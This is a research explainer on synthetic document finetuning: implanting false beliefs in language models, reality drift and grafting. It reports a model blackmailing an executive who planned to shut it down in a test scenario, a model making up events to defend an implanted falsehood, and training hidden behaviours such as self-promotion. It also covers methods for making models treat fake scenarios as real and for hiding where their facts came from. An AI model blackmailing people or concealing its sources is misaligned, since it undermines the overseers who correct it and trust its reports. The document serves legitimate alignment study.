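The experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, the model trained on the heavily labelled documents and on answers to 150 open-ended questions about the claim. The original model, which had not been trained on the claim, wrote these answers, so they either denied the eruption or did not mention it. Training on them kept the model from asserting the claim in conversation while it learned to predict the documents.

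The loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 14 to 33 per cent. The loss also fell to 1.12 in training without the extra questions, so a model that denied the eruption could predict the documents as well as one that accepted it.

In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. They concluded that training has an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that it tends to reach this solution even though another fits the documents equally well. The rise was largest for the most plausible claims, which had also shown the strongest Negation Neglect. The researchers call their explanation partial because it does not identify where the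 bias comes from.

The extra questions in the first phase may instead have taught the model to deny the eruption in conversation without changing what it had learned from the documents. The denial would then have been an isolated answer that further training could easily remove. The experiment would show that a habit of denial is fragile, but it would be weaker evidence about whether a model can stably represent the claim as false. A truth probe applied at the end of the first phase might help distinguish the two interpretations.

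### Is the update ever reasonable?

The models learned almost opposite things from "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win", although the two mean the same thing. A reader who had never heard of a rumour might think it slightly more likely after seeing thousands of documents denounce it, because people seldom go to such trouble over a story that nobody believes. One participant in an online discussion of the study accepted this point but noted that it cannot explain the results, because a reasonable reader would update in the same way on both phrasings.

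Others in the discussion compared this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly. One of the study's researchers replied that clear labels like those in the documents appear to cancel the effect in people, but was unsure whether any studies had examined longer periods. Someone who half remembers a story years later may well recall Sheeran and a gold medal but forget the warning. But people routinely learn at school what earlier societies believed about medicine or astronomy without adopting those beliefs.

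### Does it happen outside finetuning?

Models treat Harry Potter as fictional, but a great many texts describe him as a character in books and films. The researchers pointed this out in response to readers who took the example as a sign that models ignore labels in finetuning but not in the original training. Like the denials that worked, these texts state the truth in their own sentences instead of attaching a label to a false story. The example therefore does not show what a model would learn from only the novels and a warning on the cover.

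Another reader suggested that the variety of the original training data makes the difference. A model that has learned to predict Sheeran's name whenever the 2024 sprint final is mentioned will do badly on texts that name Lyles, so it has to learn which contexts call for each answer. When nearly all the text about the race repeats the false story, training doesn't require the model to make that distinction. The experiment with corrections fits this account, since belief fell by more than half when the true answer was put back into the documents, though not to its original level.

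The finetuning method may also be partly responsible. Like the other SDF studies, Mayne and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of changing all the weights freely. Readers wondered whether such a restricted update could change the model's answers without changing its deeper knowledge. Varying the rank of the adapters made little difference, but the service they used limited the rank to 64. They did not try full finetuning. One of them said they would be surprised if it changed the results, but agreed that someone should check.

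The learning rate is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In one theory, training approximates ideal Bayesian updating only when the step sizes are suitable and the data is well mixed. Finetuning on thousands of documents about one claim does not meet those conditions. The reader who raised this suggested training with smaller steps, closer to those of the original training, on a large collection of documents that denied many different claims. The researchers agreed this was worth trying.

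The researchers also suspect that models have been trained on too few annotated documents to learn what the annotations imply. If so, a model could learn this from examples that pair labelled stories with texts plainly describing the same stories as false. A small version of this experiment gave mixed or negative results, but the researchers think a larger one, run during the original training, might succeed.

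Retracted scientific papers are the closest natural example of documents labeled as false. A publisher usually leaves the paper in place and adds a notice that its conclusions are unreliable. In rough early experiments, the team found cases in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. The model had learned both the conclusions and the retraction but did not connect them. These cases are not conclusive, because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction and other articles that repeated the findings.

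### Recognising a falsehood while learning it

The largest Qwen model accepted the claims 15.3 per cent of the time when it read the labelled documents in its prompt, and 88.6 per cent of the time after it had trained on them. It could clearly understand the warnings when it read them, but this did not stop it from learning the false claims in training.

The comparison is not quite even, because a model with the documents in its prompt can refer to the warning as it writes its answer, whereas a finetuned model has only what its weights retained. The warnings may have had no effect on the finetuned model during training, or it may have learned them as text without connecting them to the claims. The retracted papers look more like the second case. One could investigate this by asking the finetuned models what kind of documents reported Sheeran's victory and whether those documents described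 it as true.

Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that a model automatically recognizes a falsehood when it has learned related facts. Rejecting inverse-cube gravity requires a model to recall some physics and work out that it conflicts with the claim, whereas the model could have rejected Sheeran's medal just by using a warning in the same document, sometimes in the next sentence. Training on the claim and the warning together did not lead the model to correct the claim.

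This also affects how far researchers can rely on SDF. Some had proposed that models learn during their original training to discount unreliable sources, for instance because misinformation tends to be less consistent and to conflict more with what they already know. Mayne and colleagues infer that any such mechanism is either weak or limited to familiar kinds of text. Slocum and colleagues' results support this, since citing famous institutions in their documents made no difference. One reader of the newer study concluded that SDF works for somewhat surprising reasons and is therefore less likely to keep working. If developers taught models to apply labels that mark claims as false during training, documents that a model recognised as false might no longer change what it believes.

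## Facts supplied in the prompt, and side effects on what a model takes to be real

SDF can implant a fact firmly, but each new fact or set of facts needs its own finetuning run. A false fact in the prompt can be changed without finetuning, but an ordinary model usually cites the prompt as its source and often drops the claim when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the advantages of both with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever fact appears inside a tag in its prompt.

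### Training on many facts at once

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, spread evenly over the four plausibility classes. For each fact used in training, newer Claude models wrote up to 500 documents that treat it as true, as in ordinary SDF. The difference is that each training example begins with a system prompt that contains the document's fact inside a "facts" tag. For example, a document titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot" follows a tag containing the claim that the Juno mission found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished.

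The model learns to predict the document but not the tag. Because the tag indicates what each document presents as true, the model can predict documents better by learning to rely on the tag in general. The main model, based on Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts.

A model trained only on documents applied this habit too broadly. It believed false facts at a rate of 0.56 when its prompt had no tag, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models. The researchers therefore added ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. They also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of a falsehood.

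For testing, they put a new fact in the tag and then chat with the model as usual. In one example, the tag contains the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asks for the elevation of Canada's capital.

### Acting on a fact without citing it

A model counts as believing the fact only if its answer follows the fact and never gives the tag or system prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. A model that writes "the provided facts state that" before giving a Himalayan altitude fails. The rule is meant to separate a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge from one going along with a premise. It made a large difference in one test, where the original Qwen3-8B followed the false fact 30 per cent of the time, but did so without citing the prompt only 8 per cent of the time.

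On simple questions about unseen facts, Sutradhar and Roger report a belief rate of 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, the rate rises by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase. An appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for the 100-fact model when answers that cite the prompt don't count, so the 0.65 may include some answers that cite the prompt.

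Every fact in this comparison came with 100 documents, so models trained on more facts also trained on more text. A separate experiment suggests that the variety of facts matters more than the amount of text. With only 40 facts, going from 1 to 500 documents per fact raised the belief rate from 0.21 to 0.32. The model at the top of that range had trained on 20,000 documents, twice as many as the 100-fact model, but its belief rate for new facts was still much lower. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, since the 40-fact experiment used documents alone.

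The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. The researchers also tested 25 false claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 25 counterfactual edits from RippleEdits, such as the claim that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Belief in these rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. Over the same range, belief in the researchers' own facts rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

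The largest model trained, Qwen3.6-27B, gave a less encouraging result. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed a new false fact about 90 per cent of the time, but its rate of believing the fact without citing the prompt never exceeded 20 per cent, so it had mostly learned to obey the tag. It is unclear whether size was the reason, because only one model of this size was trained.

### Comparison with SDF on single facts

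Sutradhar and Roger compared the prompt-conditioned model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on one fact. Its results were close to theirs on causal implications and Fermi estimates for egregious, subtle and before-cutoff facts. The prompt-conditioned model cited the prompt far more often on downstream tasks such as debugging code. It also abandoned its facts more readily when a user pushed back twice or when a question assumed the true fact.

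It fell short on after-cutoff facts in every test, although these are the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF. Because these facts postdate the model's training data, they don't conflict with anything it learned earlier, but the model also has no memory of the events, so it attributes the facts to its prompt.

The Fermi questions seem easier than those in Slocum and colleagues' study. The altitude of Canada's capital is one step from the fact in the tag, whereas a bakery's maintenance budget is several steps from an oven temperature. Another question asks how many years passed between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account", and its tag states that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. That wording encourages the model to treat the tag as a premise. The model referred to "the given account" in its reasoning, but the judge still counted the answer as not citing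 the prompt.

In some answers, a false fact does affect what the model says about related facts. In one case, the tag given to a prompt-conditioned OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history has it starting in Cupertino in 1976, the model replied that Apple had rebranded its Cupertino offices as a "global headquarters" in 2006, which had confused people. The model made up this event to defend the false fact, much as SDF models do in debates.

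The researchers also tried the method on the kind of test they had designed it for, using a scenario from Anthropic that tests for blackmail. In the scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers used a prompt-conditioned Qwen3.6-27B that had been trained further with rewards for not citing its prompt. With no added fact, this model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. With a fact in the tag stating that the mailbox was a live corporate account, it did so in 8 of 120, which is not a clear change. However, the model had suspected a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the fact, so the fact could not have reduced suspicion by much.

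### Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt

To make the model cite the prompt less, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored 1 if it acted on the false fact without mentioning the tag or prompt anywhere, and 0 otherwise. The model then cited the prompt less on other kinds of questions too, and stuck to the false facts more often when challenged. It did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the true fact.

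The reward is almost the same as the belief measure. Before this stage, a model's not mentioning the prompt was some evidence that it treated the fact as its own knowledge, because nobody had trained it specifically to omit the source. Afterwards, it might only have learned not to mention the prompt. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They tested the model on different kinds of questions from those used for the reward, but a habit of omitting the source could carry over to those too.

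In some of the researchers' failed attempts, the model scored well for the wrong reasons. At a higher learning rate, it stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0. In another version, the researchers required at least 200 characters of reasoning, but 17 per cent of the answers that passed still did not show genuine belief.

### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked at the model's activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words, rather than a truth probe, which needs training statements labelled true or false. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a refinement of the logit lens.

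The first step is to measure how a tiny change in a middle layer's activation would change the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many texts and positions gives one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and h_final is the one at the last layer. The averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

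To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens skips the multiplication and so assumes that activations use the same coordinates in every layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and in the last layer the first favours "true" and the second favours "false". The logit lens would read a middle-layer activation of (2, 1) as "true". If later layers usually swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens swaps them too, gets (1, 2), and reads "false".

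Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the blackmail scenario. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's readings before the model had written anything. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the patterns the lens reads affect the model's answers. When the researchers replaced the "France" pattern in the activations with the one for "China", Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

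Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of 50 words related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "untrue". The list includes 35 Chinese words because readings from Qwen models mix English and Chinese. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, measured just after the model has read the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
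|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Per-fact SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Per-fact SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

When the tag contains a false fact, words for falsity appear in the original model but hardly at all in the prompt-conditioned model. Readings taken while the models answer questions show a similar pattern. These results give no sign that the prompt-conditioned model recognises the fact as false and hides that recognition.

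But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag. For simple false statements in an ordinary system prompt, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The trained models may have become more likely to accept anything in a system prompt as true, or they may represent falsity in a way that the lens detects less well. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change the results, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

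The readings also don't predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model will give up. After two rebuttals, it still held the false fact in only 47 per cent of conversations, and how often it held a fact was almost uncorrelated with that fact's falsity count (0.03). After the reward training, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was more likely to give up facts with higher counts.

A low count may also miss some kinds of disbelief. The English part of the list doesn't include "fictional" or "hypothetical", so a model could treat the claim as a story, as Kimi K2.5 did with the San Francisco earthquake, and still get a low count. According to Anthropic, the representations the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers suppressed those representations. A model might therefore represent the true fact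 in activity that the lens doesn't pick out.

### Bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong

An implanted fact can also spread too far. Slocum and colleagues tested for this after implanting their false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval. Some of their questions were close to the topic, such as how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. Others were distantly related, such as what to consider when choosing a career in health policy. A third group was unrelated but contained words that might trigger the fact, as in a request for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

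The SDF model used Relyvrio in its career advice as an example of a treatment that raises difficult policy questions. It also gave the novel a character whose sister had died of the disease the drug treats. The researchers counted any mention of the drug or the vote on it, whether the details were true or false. Models trained only on synthetic documents mentioned their topic much more often than the original model did.

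Training on these documents makes the whole topic more likely to come up, which differs from the spread of a weight edit through overlapping weights. Nearly every training document is about that topic, so a model can predict the documents better by expecting it everywhere. This is not an inference from the fact, since Relyvrio's approval has no bearing on most careers in health policy.

This is why Slocum and colleagues add web text to the training data and start each synthetic document with a marker that the model doesn't learn to write. Expecting Relyvrio on ordinary web pages makes the model's predictions worse, so the web text trains it not to. The marker lets the model learn to expect the topic only after seeing the marker, which ordinary conversations don't contain. The "facts" tag in prompt-conditioned SDF works similarly, except that it also specifies which fact to believe.

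The marker reduced unwanted mentions further than web text alone, especially on distant questions, though the models still mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model did. Leaving out the web text increased mentions, and training the model to write the marker as well weakened its belief in the fact. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also cut mentions sharply, but it weakened belief too.

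The topic of an implanted fact may be present in a model's activations even when the model doesn't mention it. Researchers compared a small Qwen model before and after SDF while it read 2,000 samples of ordinary, unrelated web text. The average difference in activations still encoded information about the implanted fact. When they pushed the activations further in the same direction, the model wrote text resembling its training documents.

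### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents often describe people, companies and studies that don't exist. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on such documents can make it treat other invented things as real even when the documents never mention them. They call this reality drift.

Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of test. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the next word:

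p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

They average this over three wordings and three system prompts. Separation is the average for 24 real things minus the average for 24 matched fictional ones, so 1 is a perfect distinction and 0 is none. One set of pairs uses invented names, such as the mineral "orrenite" matched with olivine, and the other uses famous fiction, such as Hogwarts matched with Eton College.

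| Model | p(real), real things | p(real), invented things | Separation, invented | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Per-fact SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

After SDF on a single fact, models put the probability that invented things were real at about a third on average, but remained confident about real things. The prompt-conditioned model kept much more of its ability to tell the two apart. The comparison probably favours that model, because its system prompts in this test contained no tag and so no false fact was in force, while each SDF model always has one in its weights. The researchers also don't report adding web text or a masked marker when they trained the SDF models.

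The marker could have made a large difference. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing a hidden behaviour, such as the model promoting itself to users. On average, the model gave made-up things a 58.8 per cent probability of being real without a marker and 27.7 per cent with one. The marker also reduced the intended behaviour, lowering the model's score for it by 12.8 points out of 100.

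### Training before the model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. SDF usually starts from the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues suspected that this interferes with what post-training has taught the model. Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the synthetic documents and adds the resulting weight change to the assistant:

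W_grafted = W_assistant + (W_base after documents − W_base).

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 after the documents and 0.7 in the assistant, its grafted value is 0.9.

They tested this on Qwen3-14B with five false claims from Mayne and colleagues. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also includes an earlier stage of the SDF training, at which belief was similar to the grafted model's, because the fully trained SDF model believed the claims more. Decisiveness is the average of |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability that the model prefers one item to another, so it is 0 if every choice is a coin toss.

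| Model | Belief in the claims | General capability | Separation, made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| SDF, earlier stage | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

At a similar level of belief, grafting did much less damage on all three other measures.

Drift was worse in the models with hidden behaviours. In Qwen3-14B, separation for made-up things fell from 87.4 to 31.4 after ordinary SDF, and was 69.7 after grafting. The SDF model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent in the original model.

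Some of this could in principle be a reasonable update, since someone who learns that several unfamiliar companies exist might become more willing to believe in the next one. That reasoning could hardly extend to Harry Potter. Another experiment suggests that believing the documents doesn't necessarily cause drift. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on documents about one of the hidden behaviours and then post-trained it themselves. The model became just as confident that the things named in the documents were real, but its average for unrelated made-up things was only 5 points above that of a comparison model trained without the documents. Their post-training used 200,000 examples, a fraction of what a developer would use.

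It is also unclear whether the main change is that invented things look more real or that real things look less so. In the question test, invented things come to look real. With truth probes on Qwen3-14B, most of the change was in real things, whose average fell from 76 to 60 per cent after ordinary SDF, while the average for invented things rose only from 45 to 50. The damage was smaller after grafting on both measures.

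Grafting can also weaken the intended effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the hidden behaviours scored 74.6 out of 100 after ordinary SDF and 42.5 after grafting, even though belief in what the documents had invented was slightly stronger after grafting.
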